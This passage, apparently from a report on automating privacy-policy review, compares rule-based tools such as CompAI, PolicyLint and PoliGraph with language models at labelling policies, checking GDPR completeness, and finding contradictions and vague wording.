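| Data protection officer's contact details | The officer's e-mail address | 0.26 |

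The models did well on names and short noun phrases but had trouble deciding where statements about retention periods began and ended, which companies tend to write as whole sentences. A marking counted as correct only if it was similar enough to the experts' marking, based on the average of a measure of shared words and a measure of meaning. Some of the low scores therefore reflect statements that the model found but marked with the wrong boundaries. An authority that only wants to know whether a policy mentions retention could tolerate such errors.

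Confusing one requirement with another is more serious. Policies often list an e-mail address without making clear whether it belongs to the company or to its data protection officer. They also rarely specify whether a purpose is meant as a legitimate interest or what its legal basis is. The difficulty in these cases lies partly in the policy, and a better model could not recover information the company left out.

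Self-correction usually made the models mark more phrases, which raised recall and lowered precision, even though they were prompted to leave out anything doubtful. At the passage level, F1 fell for six of the eight models. One version of DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly six times as many markings after reviewing its own work, which raised its recall from 0.22 to 0.66 but lowered its precision from 0.53 to 0.27. A model's review of its own work therefore does not replace a check by someone else.

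### Six older tools against two language models

Unlike most studies of language models, *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, which Aryal, Saha and colleagues published in July 2026, also runs the older tools on the same policies. They searched the literature from 2018 to 2023 and found 27 tools, but only six met their conditions of running on an ordinary laptop and accepting new policies. PolicyLint looks for contradictions, AutoCompliance and PolicyChecker test policies against the GDPR, and PurPliance and PolicyPulse extract semantic roles. PoliGraph filters contradictions, compares a policy's terms with Californian law and summarises practices across policies.

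Aryal and colleagues ran the tools on the policies of ten popular free apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT, which total 52,601 words. They gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with two prompts. The simple prompt described only the task and the output format, as a user without expertise might. The detailed prompt added definitions and rules, many of them from the papers that introduced the tools. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in their output, to zero. Where they could not prepare an answer key in advance, two of them judged the results by hand and counted borderline cases as errors. Model fees for all the experiments were about $350.

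None of the six tools produces OPP-115's labels, so for the labelling task the researchers compared the models' labels with the law students' merged labels on ten OPP-115 policies. They tested the two largest categories and their attributes. The table shows F1 scores in per cent.

| Category | Gemini, simple prompt | Gemini, detailed prompt | GPT, simple prompt | GPT, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
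| First-party collection | 74.5 | 72.7 | 67.9 | 66.4 |
| Third-party sharing | 84.9 | 83.5 | 73.1 | 82.4 |

The best scores in the paper's main text are 84.5% for third-party sharing and 72.7% for first-party collection. The slightly higher figures in the table come from the paper's detailed results and are consistent with the precision and recall listed there. Aryal and colleagues suggest that sharing is easier to label because companies often describe it explicitly in its own section, while statements about collection can appear anywhere, such as in a paragraph about customer support.

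They also conclude that using Gemini is comparable to adding another human annotator, because its F1 scores are close to the students' kappa of 0.76. This comparison is weak because kappa, unlike F1, corrects for chance agreement. OPP-115's labels may also have been in the models' training data. Still, the result shows that a general model with a short prompt can reproduce much of the students' annotation.

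The researchers checked role extraction on a sample of about 10% of the output from all ten app policies, and on all the output from TikTok's. They judged each extracted data type, action, receiver and purpose separately.

| Task and text | Older tool's precision | Language models' precision |
|---|---|---|
| PurPliance's task, sample | 79.8% | 76.7–96.2% |
| PurPliance's task, TikTok | 83.8% | 86.1–98.7% |
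| PolicyPulse's task, sample | 55.4% | 65.0–88.1% |
| PolicyPulse's task, TikTok | 59.9% | 70.1–91.1% |

Only 55% of PurPliance's answers about purposes were correct, compared with more than 84% for the other roles. PolicyPulse did worst on receivers.

These figures measure only precision, and the models do less well on the number of correct elements extracted. On TikTok's policy, Gemini with the detailed prompt extracted 236 elements, of which 233 were correct. PurPliance extracted 420, of which 352 were correct, so it made far more mistakes but also found about 50% more correct elements. On PolicyPulse's task, three of the four combinations of model and prompt returned fewer correct elements than PolicyPulse. Some of the difference may come from how finely each method divides a sentence, but a regulator who wants a full list of a company's practices could not choose a method on precision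 alone.

### Cost, repeatability and the wording of prompts

Rules fail when a company writes in a way the rules' designers did not anticipate. A company could replace the example sentence with "Partners who help keep the app free may see where you are", which contains neither "share" nor "location". When Aryal and colleagues used PoliGraph to list the data types, recipients and purposes in the ten app policies, 98.2% of the items it listed were correct, but it found only 50.9% of the items in the policies. The language models found 72.6% to 84.9%, and over 90% of the items they listed were correct. They also outperformed the older tools on most of the compliance and contradiction tasks.

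The older tools have practical advantages. Once installed, they cost almost nothing to run and don't depend on an outside company's service. They process every policy the same way, and when one makes a mistake, its developer can often trace it to a particular rule or component and correct it. An authority that has to defend a finding against a company's lawyers would value this.

A language model's output depends on the wording of the prompt, but more detailed prompts were not reliably better. Adding definitions of the categories raised GPT's F1 score for third-party sharing by more than nine points, but slightly lowered its score for first-party collection and both of Gemini's scores. On the role-extraction samples, the detailed prompt raised Gemini's precision on PurPliance's task from 79.9% to 96.2%, but lowered GPT's precision on PolicyPulse's task from 88.1% to 65.0%. Aryal and colleagues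 also tried adding a worked example to the prompt, which brought no consistent improvement.

A single published score is hard to interpret because results depend on the wording of the prompt. If researchers try several prompts and report the best result on the same documents, the score partly reflects luck in choosing a prompt. An authority would need to choose its prompt using one set of labelled documents and measure accuracy on another. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the prompt or the supplier updated the model. Otherwise, two companies with identical policies might get different results.

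Language models can quote the sentences on which they base an answer, which makes their flags easier for a person to check. In the contradiction task, Aryal and colleagues compared 1,504 such quotations with the policies. Depending on the model and prompt, between 92.2% and 98.2% matched the text exactly or nearly so. The researchers attributed the rest to shortened or merged sentences and found no invented ones. A model can still misinterpret a sentence it quotes accurately, and nobody can trace that error to a specific part of the model, as they could trace an error in rule-based software to a particular rule.

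The $350 bill covered repeated runs of many tasks, so it is a poor guide to the cost of reading a policy once. In *Automating GKC-CI Privacy Policy Annotations with LLMs*, Chanenson, Pickering and Apthorpe (2025) compared 50 language models at labelling information flows, such as who sends data to whom and under what conditions. The best model was 90.65% accurate, and labelling cost $0.23 to $0.44 per policy. At those prices, one pass through the 703,791 policies that Cory and colleagues collected would cost roughly $160,000 to $310,000. In an earlier study, paying crowdworkers to label 48 excerpts from 16 policies cost about $200.

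All of these scores come from models that are no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were leading models when Aryal and colleagues chose them in January 2026, and GPT-4o is considerably older. Current models would probably miss less, although the law students' disagreements limit how much a higher score on OPP-115 could mean. Stronger models may still be as sensitive to their prompts, since the detailed prompt both helped and harmed each model in the 2026 study.

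Aryal and colleagues recommend combining the methods, with rules for straightforward statements and language models for difficult ones. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a similar approach, applied to the company's internal data rather than to privacy policies. The system classifies the data so that Meta can enforce limits on access, retention and sharing. Language models interpret new or ambiguous cases, and Meta then converts their interpretations into fixed, versioned rules. People settle the reference labels and approve any new rule that could change how the company protects data. The system uses language models less as the rules accumulate.

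## Checking a policy against what the law requires it to say

Once software has sorted the statements in a privacy policy, it can check whether any that the law requires are missing. Someone first has to turn the law into a list of tests, which takes a good deal of interpretation.

### Turning legal articles into a checklist

*AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the University of Luxembourg worked with lawyers from the firm Linklaters on a GDPR checklist and a tool, CompAI, that applies it. They began with Articles 13 and 14 and followed the cross-references to nine other articles.

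The researchers sorted the required information into 56 types, some of them subdivisions of others. For example, they divided "transfer outside Europe" by the legal ground for the transfer, such as a decision by the European Commission that the destination country protects data adequately. Three legal experts reviewed drafts of this classification in about 30 hours of meetings. They mainly debated the subdivisions and how the types relate to one another.

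The researchers then wrote 23 criteria. Each specifies information that a policy must contain, either always or only under a stated condition. They took the conditions largely from the wording of the law, reading "shall" as a duty for everyone and "where applicable" as a sign that a duty is conditional. Article 13 requires the identity and contact details of the controller and, "where applicable", of its representative (a person or company in the EU that acts for a controller based elsewhere). The researchers turned this into four criteria. Every policy must contain the controller's name and at least one way to contact it, and if the controller is outside Europe, the policy must also contain the same details for its representative.

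The table paraphrases some of the criteria.

| Condition | What the policy must contain | What settles the condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | How long the company keeps the data | Nothing to settle |
| None | The purposes of the processing | Nothing to settle |
| The policy gives consent as a legal basis | The right to withdraw consent, among other rights | The policy |
| The policy mentions transfers outside Europe | The legal ground for the transfers | The policy |
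| The company transfers data outside Europe | A statement about the transfers | Facts about the company |
| The company obtains data indirectly | The indirect origin of the data and their categories | Facts about the company |
| The company's core activities include large-scale monitoring of people | Contact details of the data protection officer | Facts about the company |

Only five of the 23 criteria apply to every policy. For 16 criteria, CompAI reports a "violation" if required information is missing. For the other seven, it reports a "warning" if the information is present but lacks some detail, and a lawyer then decides whether the law has been broken. Amaral and colleagues call a policy that passes "complete" rather than "compliant" because the tool detects only whether information is present.

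A checklist can also have gaps. Several of CompAI's 23 criteria depend on the legal basis a policy states, but none checks whether the policy states one, although the GDPR requires it. A company that doesn't state its legal basis therefore also avoids the criteria that depend on it.

### When the text cannot settle a condition

Suppose two companies publish identical privacy policies that don't mention transfers outside Europe. One keeps all its data in Germany and has left nothing out, while the other sends data to a contractor in India and has omitted something the GDPR requires. Software that analyzes only the policy text, however accurately, must give both companies the same result.

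CompAI gets around this by asking the user six questions before it checks a policy:

- Who is the controller?
- Will personal data leave Europe?
- Will anyone else receive them?
- Do the organisation's core activities include any that make a data protection officer mandatory?
- Do its activities take place inside or outside Europe?
- Does it collect data directly from people, indirectly, or both?

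The answer to the question about the controller helps the software recognise the company's name in the text. The answers to the other five questions determine which criteria apply, and the tool's report lists the rest as "not applicable".

According to Amaral and colleagues, the person answering should have legal expertise and know the company well. A company's own lawyer fits this description, but an official reading the policies of hundreds of companies usually doesn't. The official could ask each company, or look for other evidence, such as the location of its servers. Without such evidence, a flag on a conditional item is only a reason to ask the company about it.

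### How well CompAI finds omissions

The researchers collected 234 policies from the investment-fund industry, in which Linklaters is active. They used 186 to develop the tool and kept 48 for testing. Four trained students labelled most of the policies, and one of the researchers independently checked a sample of 24. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 on which sentences contained each main type of information and 0.87 on whether the policy contained it anywhere. A completeness check depends only on whether the information is present, so the labels used to test it are more reliable than the sentence labels they came from.

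CompAI combines trained classifiers, a comparison with typical sentences of each type, and keyword lists. The 48 test policies had 334 omissions, counting both violations and warnings. CompAI found 300 of them and raised 23 false alarms, for a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 89.8%. A search using only the same keywords found 174 and raised 82 false alarms.

However, the researchers applied every criterion that depends on the questionnaire to every policy, instead of using the questionnaire to decide which ones applied. All 48 policies therefore counted as incomplete. CompAI correctly flagged the name of an EU representative as missing in 45 policies, and the representative's contact details as missing in 45. These two criteria account for 90 of the 300 correct flags, but a company established in the EU needs no representative, and many of the policies came from Luxembourg's fund registry.

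Of the correct flags, 156 fall under criteria that the questionnaire would normally switch on or off. The test therefore measures how well CompAI detects missing statements, not how many funds broke the law. Leaving out the two criteria on representatives lowers precision only slightly, to 90.5%, and recall to 86.1%.

Most of the tool's mistakes began when it detected content that the policy did not contain. If it misclassifies an unrelated sentence as a statement about retention, it misses a real omission. If it wrongly identifies a contract as a company's legal basis, it flags a missing statement about data portability (the right to take one's data elsewhere), even though CompAI's own rules do not require one from that company. Four of the 11 flags under that criterion were false for this reason.

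In *CompAι*, Amaral Cejas, Abualhaija and Briand (2024) later turned the tool into a web service and tried it with two legal experts from Linklaters on two policies. CompAI identified 104 pieces of information. The experts judged nine of them wrong and found five that it had missed. For every page with relevant content, they agreed that the tool would speed up their work. But nobody timed the work, and Linklaters had helped develop the tool.

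### Claudette's three standards

A policy can contain every required item and still describe unlawful practices or be too unclear to understand. With support from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, researchers on the Claudette project at the European University Institute in Florence checked policies for missing information, unlawful practices and unclear language. In June 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply, they assessed the policies of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, WhatsApp, Twitter, Uber, Airbnb, Booking, Skyscanner, Netflix, Steam and Epic Games.

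In *Automated Processing of Privacy Policies Under the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, Contissa, Docter and colleagues (2018) assessed policies for completeness, lawfulness and clarity. For completeness, they judged whether a policy gave each of 12 kinds of required information fully or insufficiently. For lawfulness, they rated ten kinds of clauses as fair, problematic or unfair. For clarity, they marked sentences that contained unclear language, including qualifiers such as "may" and "might".

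Epic Games' policy, for example, stated that by using its websites and games, people agreed to its collection and use of their data. The researchers rated this clause unfair because the GDPR requires consent to be given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. A completeness check could not have found this problem, since nothing was missing from the clause.

None of the 14 policies fully met the researchers' standard. Of their 3,658 sentences, 401 (11.0%) contained unclear language and 1,240 (33.9%) were potentially problematic or gave insufficient information. These sentences were not necessarily unlawful, because the standard has a middle level for clauses that could be better but that an authority might accept. If a problematic clause ran over several sentences, the researchers marked all of them, so the figures overstate the number of separate problems.

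A policy could pass the check by Claudette or CompAI and fail the other, even if both tools classified its text correctly, because their checklists differ. If a policy gives only an e-mail address for the data protection officer, it passes CompAI's criterion, which accepts an e-mail address, a phone number or a postal address. Contissa and colleagues would rate the same information insufficient. They also expect every policy to explain the rights to erasure and data portability. CompAI requires an explanation of erasure only if the policy relies on consent, and of portability only if it relies on consent or a contract. The checklists differ even though both teams included or consulted lawyers and worked from Articles 13 and 14.

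The press credited the software with more than it had done. A 2018 Bloomberg article, carried by Treasury & Risk, described the findings as an analysis "conducted by artificial intelligence (AI) software". In its explanation of the project, BEUC said the results on the project's website came from human annotation. The researchers used those annotations to train Claudette. They also checked its automated results by hand, which is why they limited the experiment to 14 companies. BEUC added that people would have to analyse many more policies before machines could do the job alone.

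In the same article, Google replied that it had updated its policy and used clear and plain language. Amazon said that its policies complied with the GDPR and that Alexa users controlled their data. Facebook said that it had worked hard to comply and had sought advice from experts and officials, including its main European regulator, the Irish Data Protection Commission. None of the replies addressed a particular clause. According to the article, the researchers had published only aggregate findings, although BEUC directed readers to a website with the marked-up policies. BEUC also promised to alert data protection authorities to the research.

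### One checklist for ten laws

A company with customers in several places may have to satisfy several laws in one policy. *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale* (Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li, 2025) combines the disclosure requirements of the GDPR and nine US state laws into a list of 34 clauses. Three privacy experts read the laws separately, and their readings agreed closely before they discussed them (kappa of 0.882).

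Existing labelled corpora covered only about half of the clauses. For most of the rest, the researchers labelled passages themselves until they had 50 that contained the clause and 50 that did not. They left out one GDPR requirement, the explanation of a company's legitimate interests, because they considered it too open to interpretation. Their results therefore don't cover one of the hardest requirements to check.

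Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and run, received each policy in segments of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each clause, it had to state whether the segment contained the required content and copy out the relevant text. The F1 score averaged 0.94 over all the clauses and was never below 0.84. Earlier methods averaged 0.74 on the 12 tasks with comparable results.

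These scores come from test sets in which about half of the passages contained the clause, whereas most passages in a real policy do not. Suppose that it wrongly detects a clause in 3% of the segments that lack it, and that one detection is enough to count the clause as present. In a policy of 20 segments that omits the clause entirely, the chance of at least one false detection is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

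if the errors are independent. The software would then miss nearly half of such omissions, despite being right about 97% of the individual segments. A regulator would therefore need error rates for whole policies. The perfect score for one clause, on the sale of biometric data, also means little, because the researchers had found only one passage that contained it.

Xie and colleagues then ran their method on the policies of 4,896 websites. They found a statement about retention on 74% and the right to complain to an authority on 57%. Of the ten laws, only the GDPR requires the retention statement in the privacy policy. (California requires it in a separate notice.) An American retailer without European customers may lawfully leave it out of its policy, so the 26% of websites without one did not necessarily break the law.

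The researchers state that they measured which clauses companies discuss and did not judge compliance, because that would have required determining which laws apply to each website. This is the same problem as with conditional duties, except that the uncertainty is about whether an entire law applies. Even among the large European companies in the study, 10% had no detectable statement about retention. The GDPR presumably applies to most of these companies, so a regulator could sensibly start with them, but someone would still have to read the policies to rule out software errors.

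### Older tools and language models on the same policies

AutoCompliance (2021) uses a trained classifier to check policies against Article 13. PolicyChecker (2023) applies rules to the roles it extracts from each sentence, such as who shares which data. It covers Articles 13 and 14 and has separate checks for universal duties, conditional duties and the legal basis. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* compares both tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the ten app policies and the simple and detailed prompts described earlier. Aryal and colleagues prepared the answer key by hand. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

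| Task | Older tool | Gemini, simple prompt | Gemini, detailed prompt | GPT, simple prompt | GPT, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance's | 48 | 85 | 90 | 94 | 92 |
| PolicyChecker's | 68.7 | 79.1 | 89.9 | 60.4 | 89.4 |

AutoCompliance's accuracy was 78%, but the published figures imply that a program that always answered "no" would have reached about 75%.

The prompt mattered much more for PolicyChecker's task. With the simple prompt, GPT scored lower than the older tool. The detailed prompt, which defined the universal, conditional and legal-basis requirements, raised GPT's score by 29 points and Gemini's by almost 11. On AutoCompliance's simpler task, the detailed prompt raised Gemini's score but slightly lowered GPT's. Aryal and colleagues suggest that models need precise criteria for tasks that involve finer distinctions and depend more on context. Lawyers therefore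 still need to write down the conditions, even when a language model is used to analyze the policy.

In one of their examples, a policy said "we take steps to verify your identity before granting you access" to personal information. The language models labelled this as the right of access and AutoCompliance did not, and the researchers counted the models as correct. The sentence implies that users can get access, but it does not mention a legal right to it or explain how to use that right, so a stricter answer key might have favoured AutoCompliance. With only ten policies and one answer key, a few decisions of this kind could shift the scores noticeably.

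### People and a language model under Saudi law

Saudi Arabia has fully enforced its Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) since 2024. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) examined 100 online shops operating there, 91 of which had a privacy policy. It checked whether each policy stated how long the company keeps data, the right to have data destroyed, the right to request a copy, and a way to complain. Two researchers independently read almost all of the policies, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.71, and then resolved their differences. The study also put the same four questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, once for each policy. Only 31 of the 100 shops had a policy that covered all four items.

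| Item | Agreement between GPT-5 and the researchers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Retention period | 96% | 0.91 |
| Right to destruction | 92% | 0.85 |
| Right to a copy | 58% | 0.31 |
| Way to complain | 81% | 0.64 |

The low figure for copies comes mostly from the wording of the question, which followed the Saudi regulation in specifying a copy "in a readable and clear format". Many policies offered a copy without mentioning the format. The researchers deliberately accepted these policies because they granted the essential right, but GPT-5 applied the wording literally and did not accept them. This difference explains 31 of the 38 disagreements about copies. An authority could remove most of them by deciding whether the format matters and stating its decision in the prompt.

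In six other cases, GPT-5 accepted a right of "access" or data portability as a right to a copy. That is reasonable under the GDPR, where access includes a copy, but Saudi law treats the two as separate rights. Alashwali and Alhuzali suggest the model was answering in the context of a different law. Regulators in countries whose laws resemble the GDPR should test for this error, because the wrong answers look plausible to anyone who knows the European rules.

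Of the 66 disagreements on all four items, the researchers attributed only two to plain errors by the model, both involving contact details in a web page's footer, outside the policy. Four were the researchers' own mistakes. In one, they had recorded a general right to destruction, but the policy let people have their details removed only if they disagreed with changes to it. GPT-5's answer reflected the condition. In another, they had overlooked a statement in a 5,930-word policy. The remaining 60 disagreements were about how strictly to read the question or the policy.

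### "We keep your data for as long as necessary"

The difference between mentioning an item and saying enough about it is easiest to see in a single sentence. Suppose that a policy's only statement on retention is "We keep your data for as long as necessary." The GDPR requires the period for which the company will store the data or, if that is not possible, the criteria it uses to determine the period. Testing the sentence against this rule takes four steps:

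1. Does the policy say anything about how long the company keeps data? It does.
2. Does it give a period? It does not.
3. Could the company have given one? The text does not say. A shop that deletes order records after ten years could have, whereas a company that must keep evidence until a lawsuit ends may not know the date.
4. Does the policy give criteria for determining the period? "As long as necessary" has the form of a criterion, but the GDPR already forbids companies to keep personal data longer than their purposes require. The sentence adds nothing to that rule, and a customer cannot use it to work out when the company will delete anything.

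Most of the checks in this section stop at step 1. CompAI tests only whether a policy states a storage time. On the 48 fund policies, it caught eight of the ten that omitted one and raised two false alarms. Xie and colleagues detected retention statements with an F1 score of 0.96 to 0.97, among their better results. They chose not to classify what the statements said, because a policy may give either a retention period or a criterion for setting it, and the criteria vary widely. Contissa and colleagues go further and rate as insufficient a general statement that the company keeps data as long as necessary.

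The choice of test can greatly change how many policies pass. In the Saudi study, 42 of the 91 policies said something about retention. All 42 gave a criterion, such as "as long as necessary" or "as long as permitted by law", but only eight also gave a specific period. So 46% of the policies pass if any criterion is enough, but only 9% pass if a specific period is required. GPT-5's 96% agreement with the researchers covers only whether a policy mentions retention. The researchers classified the details without the model. One coded them and the other reviewed the coding, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

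Software can do part of the later steps if someone breaks them into smaller questions. It can check for a number with a unit of time, an event that starts the retention period (such as the closing of an account), and the kind of data concerned. "We delete your order history two years after you close your account" has all three. "We keep your data for as long as our legal obligations require" has none, but a lawyer might accept it from a company that names those obligations elsewhere in the policy. Someone with legal authority would have to decide whether such wording is enough before anyone could write a test for it.

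## Finding contradictions and vague wording

A company can also mislead people by promising something in one paragraph of its privacy policy and taking it back in another, or by using wording so broad that it rules nothing out. Software has done much worse at finding these problems than at finding missing items.

### How PolicyLint compares statements

Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2019), in *PolicyLint*, give the example of a recipe app. One sentence of its policy was "We do not collect personally identifiable information from our users." A later one began "We may collect your email address". To notice the conflict, software has to recognise the first sentence as a denial and know that an e-mail address is personal information. PolicyLint does this in four steps:

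1. It picks out the actor, action, type of data and recipient in each sentence about collecting or sharing data. It also works out which verbs a "not" applies to, so "We do not sell, rent, or trade" counts as three denials.
2. It arranges terms from general to specific. From phrases such as "demographic information, such as your age and gender", collected from thousands of policies, it learns that age is a kind of demographic information. It builds one hierarchy for data and another for recipients.
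3. It converts sharing into collection. If a company shares location data with an advertiser, PolicyLint records that the advertiser collects location data.
4. It compares affirmations with denials. The data in the affirmation may be the same as, narrower than or broader than the data in the denial, and so may the recipient, which gives nine combinations.

Andow and colleagues call five of the nine types "logical contradictions". The recipe app's policy contains one, because it denies collecting a broad category of data and then admits collecting something within it. The other four types are "narrowing definitions", such as "We collect personal information" followed by "We do not collect your name". These may be reasonable exceptions.

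PolicyLint analyzed the privacy policies of 11,430 popular Android apps, collected in 2017, and found logical contradictions in 14.2%, or 17.7% with narrowing definitions included. The researchers checked 510 of the logical contradictions by hand and accepted 496, a precision of 97.3%. Some contradictions came from templates, three of which accounted for 59 contradictory policies. The researchers e-mailed the companies and reached 244, of which 11 replied and three corrected their policies. One company disagreed, arguing that an e-mail address is personal information only if it contains something identifying, such as a name.

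### Most of the flags were false alarms

While developing PoliGraph, Cui and colleagues read all 86 contradictions that PolicyLint reported in their test set and judged 79 to be false alarms. Their paper elsewhere gives the total as 83, with seven real contradictions, but either way about 8% of the flags were correct. PolicyLint had missed differences that a human reader would notice.

| What differs | The company affirms | The company denies |
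|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collecting data to provide the service | Collecting data for advertising |
| People concerned | Collecting personal data | Collecting personal data from minors |
| Action | Sharing data with third parties | Selling data to third parties |
| Definition | Using "anonymous identifiers" | Collecting personal information |

In the last row, the conflict exists only because PolicyLint's own hierarchy treats every identifier as personal information.

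Part of the gap between 97% and 8% comes from which flags the researchers checked. Andow and colleagues checked a few groups that looked especially problematic, such as policies that deny collecting personal information but admit collecting e-mail addresses. They were also more willing to count a flag as a real contradiction, for example when a company denied collecting location data but collected IP addresses, which reveal a rough location.

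Cui and colleagues extended PoliGraph to compare the data, recipient, action, purpose and people concerned, and to report a contradiction only if all five conflict. Of the 1,566 pairs of statements that PolicyLint had flagged, 211 remained. The researchers read all 211 and found that only 53, or 25.1%, were real contradictions. In most of the others, the statements differed in details that PoliGraph does not record. For example, a policy can say without contradiction that a company collects no personal data "when you visit the site" but does collect it "when you sign up".

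PurPliance also considers the purposes for which data is used. In *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps* (2021), Bui and colleagues, who developed it, report 95% precision, up from 19% for an earlier method, and 50% recall, up from 10%, which means it still missed half of the contradictions.

### Ten current policies

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (July 2026) tested contradiction detection on its ten app policies. PolicyLint flagged five contradictions, all in the policy of the shopping app Shein, and all five were wrong. PoliGraph, which only filters PolicyLint's flags, correctly rejected them, so the older tools found no real contradictions, while the two language models found some.

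| Model and prompt | Flags | Real contradictions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, simple prompt | 35 | 6 | 17.1% |
| Gemini, detailed prompt | 28 | 7 | 25.0% |
| GPT, simple prompt | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| GPT, detailed prompt | 19 | 5 | 26.3% |

The flags in the table add up to 126, but the paper's text gives a total of 120 and an average that implies 125. The discrepancy matters little because fewer than one flag in five was correct, whichever total is used.

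The 22 correct flags point to 18 distinct contradictions, because some turned up more than once. Fifteen of the 18 turned up in only one of the four searches (each a different combination of model and prompt), and none turned up in all four. Because the searches overlapped so little, there are probably other contradictions that none of them found. Nobody knows how many, because Aryal and colleagues had no complete list of the contradictions in the ten policies and so could not measure recall. An authority that ran all four searches would have to check about seven flags for every distinct contradiction it found.

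The results also varied between runs. When the researchers moved the instructions to a separate system prompt, GPT with the simple prompt went from 4 correct flags out of 44 to 10 out of 51.

Two of the researchers judged the flags and initially agreed on 90.28% of them. If each accepted about one flag in six, kappa would be about 0.65.

### What separates a contradiction from a false alarm

One of the contradictions that Aryal and colleagues accepted is in TikTok's policy. TikTok says it does not sell personal information, or share it with third parties "for purposes of cross-context behavioral advertising", meaning advertising based on what a person does across different companies' websites and apps. Elsewhere, TikTok says it shares information with service providers and business partners for business purposes that include advertising. They accepted the flag because "advertising" might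 include the behavioural kind.

TikTok's two statements do not necessarily contradict each other under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act lists advertising services among the business purposes for which a company may disclose data, but excludes cross-context behavioural advertising from them. It also does not count a service provider with a suitable contract as a third party. Whether both statements are true depends on who the "business partners" are and what they do with the data.

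The false alarm comes from WhatsApp's policy. One sentence names WhatsApp Ireland as the provider of the service for users in the EU, and another directs privacy questions to WhatsApp LLC in the United States. With the simple prompt, a language model flagged the two names as a conflict. A reader needs no legal training to dismiss this flag, only the knowledge that a corporate group can have separate companies for different regions and tasks. Comparing the words alone can't settle this case or the TikTok case, which requires statutory definitions and facts about the company's partners.

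Whether a policy contradicts itself can also depend on legal definitions. Cui and colleagues treat selling and sharing as different actions, and this was the most common reason PoliGraph rejected PolicyLint's flags. But as *Privacy Washing* notes, California's attorney general took the position in a 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora that sharing data with advertising partners was a "sale". If that is right, some companies that deny selling data but share it with advertisers do contradict themselves.

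Brackin's *Privacy Washing* examines such cases, in which a practice undermines a promise without strictly negating it. He had three language models judge 293 pairs of promises and practices from 123 policies collected in 2026. At least two of the three models found a contradiction in 32 pairs, from 15 companies. The models agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48), and no independent expert has checked the results.

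All three models accepted a pair of statements from Walmart's policy as a contradiction. The company promises not to disclose customers' text-message consent data to third parties for their marketing, but also states that it discloses all categories of personal information to certain third parties. PolicyLint's scheme would instead class this pair as a narrowing definition, and a lawyer might read the specific promise as a harmless exception to the general statement.

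### Measuring vague wording

Vague wording can prevent a contradiction, since a company that says it "may" share "certain information" has denied nothing. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) sorts vague terms into four classes: conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), possibilities ("may") and unclear quantities ("certain"). Mostly the same researchers turned this theory into a score in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016). They used software to rate how vague policies are relative to one another, so that regulators could easily pick out poor ones and target enforcement.

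Simply counting vague words such as "may" and "might", which Claudette's clarity test also marked, can be unfair to a company. "We may use your location" is accurate if the app does so only when the user turns on a map. A broad term may also be harmless because the company explains it. *VASH* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "false vagueness" and gives the example "The information we collect includes identity information and geographic location information." The rest of the sentence narrows the broad word "information".

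VASH arranges several thousand terms in a hierarchy and gives each term v a vagueness score between 0 and 100:

f(v) = α · f_s(v) + (1 − α) · f_t(v)

The first part, f_s, decreases as v has more general terms above it and as those terms get farther away. The second part, f_t, increases as v has more specific terms below it and as those terms get farther away. The weight α depends on how many terms are above and below v. "Information" therefore scores high and "full name" scores low. VASH then adjusts the score of any broad term that the policy explains, and averages the sentence scores to rate the whole policy.

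The method detected explained terms with an F1 score of 0.82. Policies contained about 100 vagueness-related terms on average, and about eight instances of false vagueness. A list of 100 terms is of little use to an official, but each policy's overall score could help them decide which policies to read first. The method is less suited to phrases such as "as long as necessary", whose vagueness doesn't come from their place in a hierarchy.

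A more specific test checks whether a company defines its terms as the law does. Cui and colleagues compared 5,255 app policies with PoliGraph's hierarchy of Californian legal terms and found conflicting definitions in 25.5% of them. In 123 policies, for example, companies called location data non-personal. PoliGraph also identifies non-standard terms, which companies often leave unexplained. "Technical information" appeared in 311 policies, but the tool found an explanation in only 126.

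On the ten policies from 2026, PoliGraph raised six flags for misleading definitions, four of them correct, and none for non-standard terms. Gemini with the simple prompt was the most precise language-model set-up, with 48 of its 64 flags correct according to the paper's text (49 in its table). GPT raised 149 flags with each prompt, and slightly more than half were correct, so it found the most real cases but also produced about 70 false alarms each time.

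A tool can correctly flag wording that is not a violation. Aryal and colleagues praise GPT for flagging "payment service providers" as a non-standard term in the video app CapCut's policy. The phrase is missing from PoliGraph's hierarchy, but most readers would understand it.

### Why these checks are harder than looking for omissions

A completeness check has a fixed list of questions, such as whether the policy mentions a retention period. But a contradiction can involve any two statements in the policy, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. In Brackin's study, the 123 policies produced 95,585 pairs of a promise and a practice, about 777 per policy. If a tool found all 32 contradictions his models confirmed and wrongly flagged just 1% of the other pairs, it would raise about 956 false flags, and only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

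Brackin's software discards most pairs before the models judge them, for instance when the two statements have little in common. This makes the task manageable but misses some real contradictions. When he repeated the study with other models and also had them judge pairs that the similarity filter had removed, the share of companies with a confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%.

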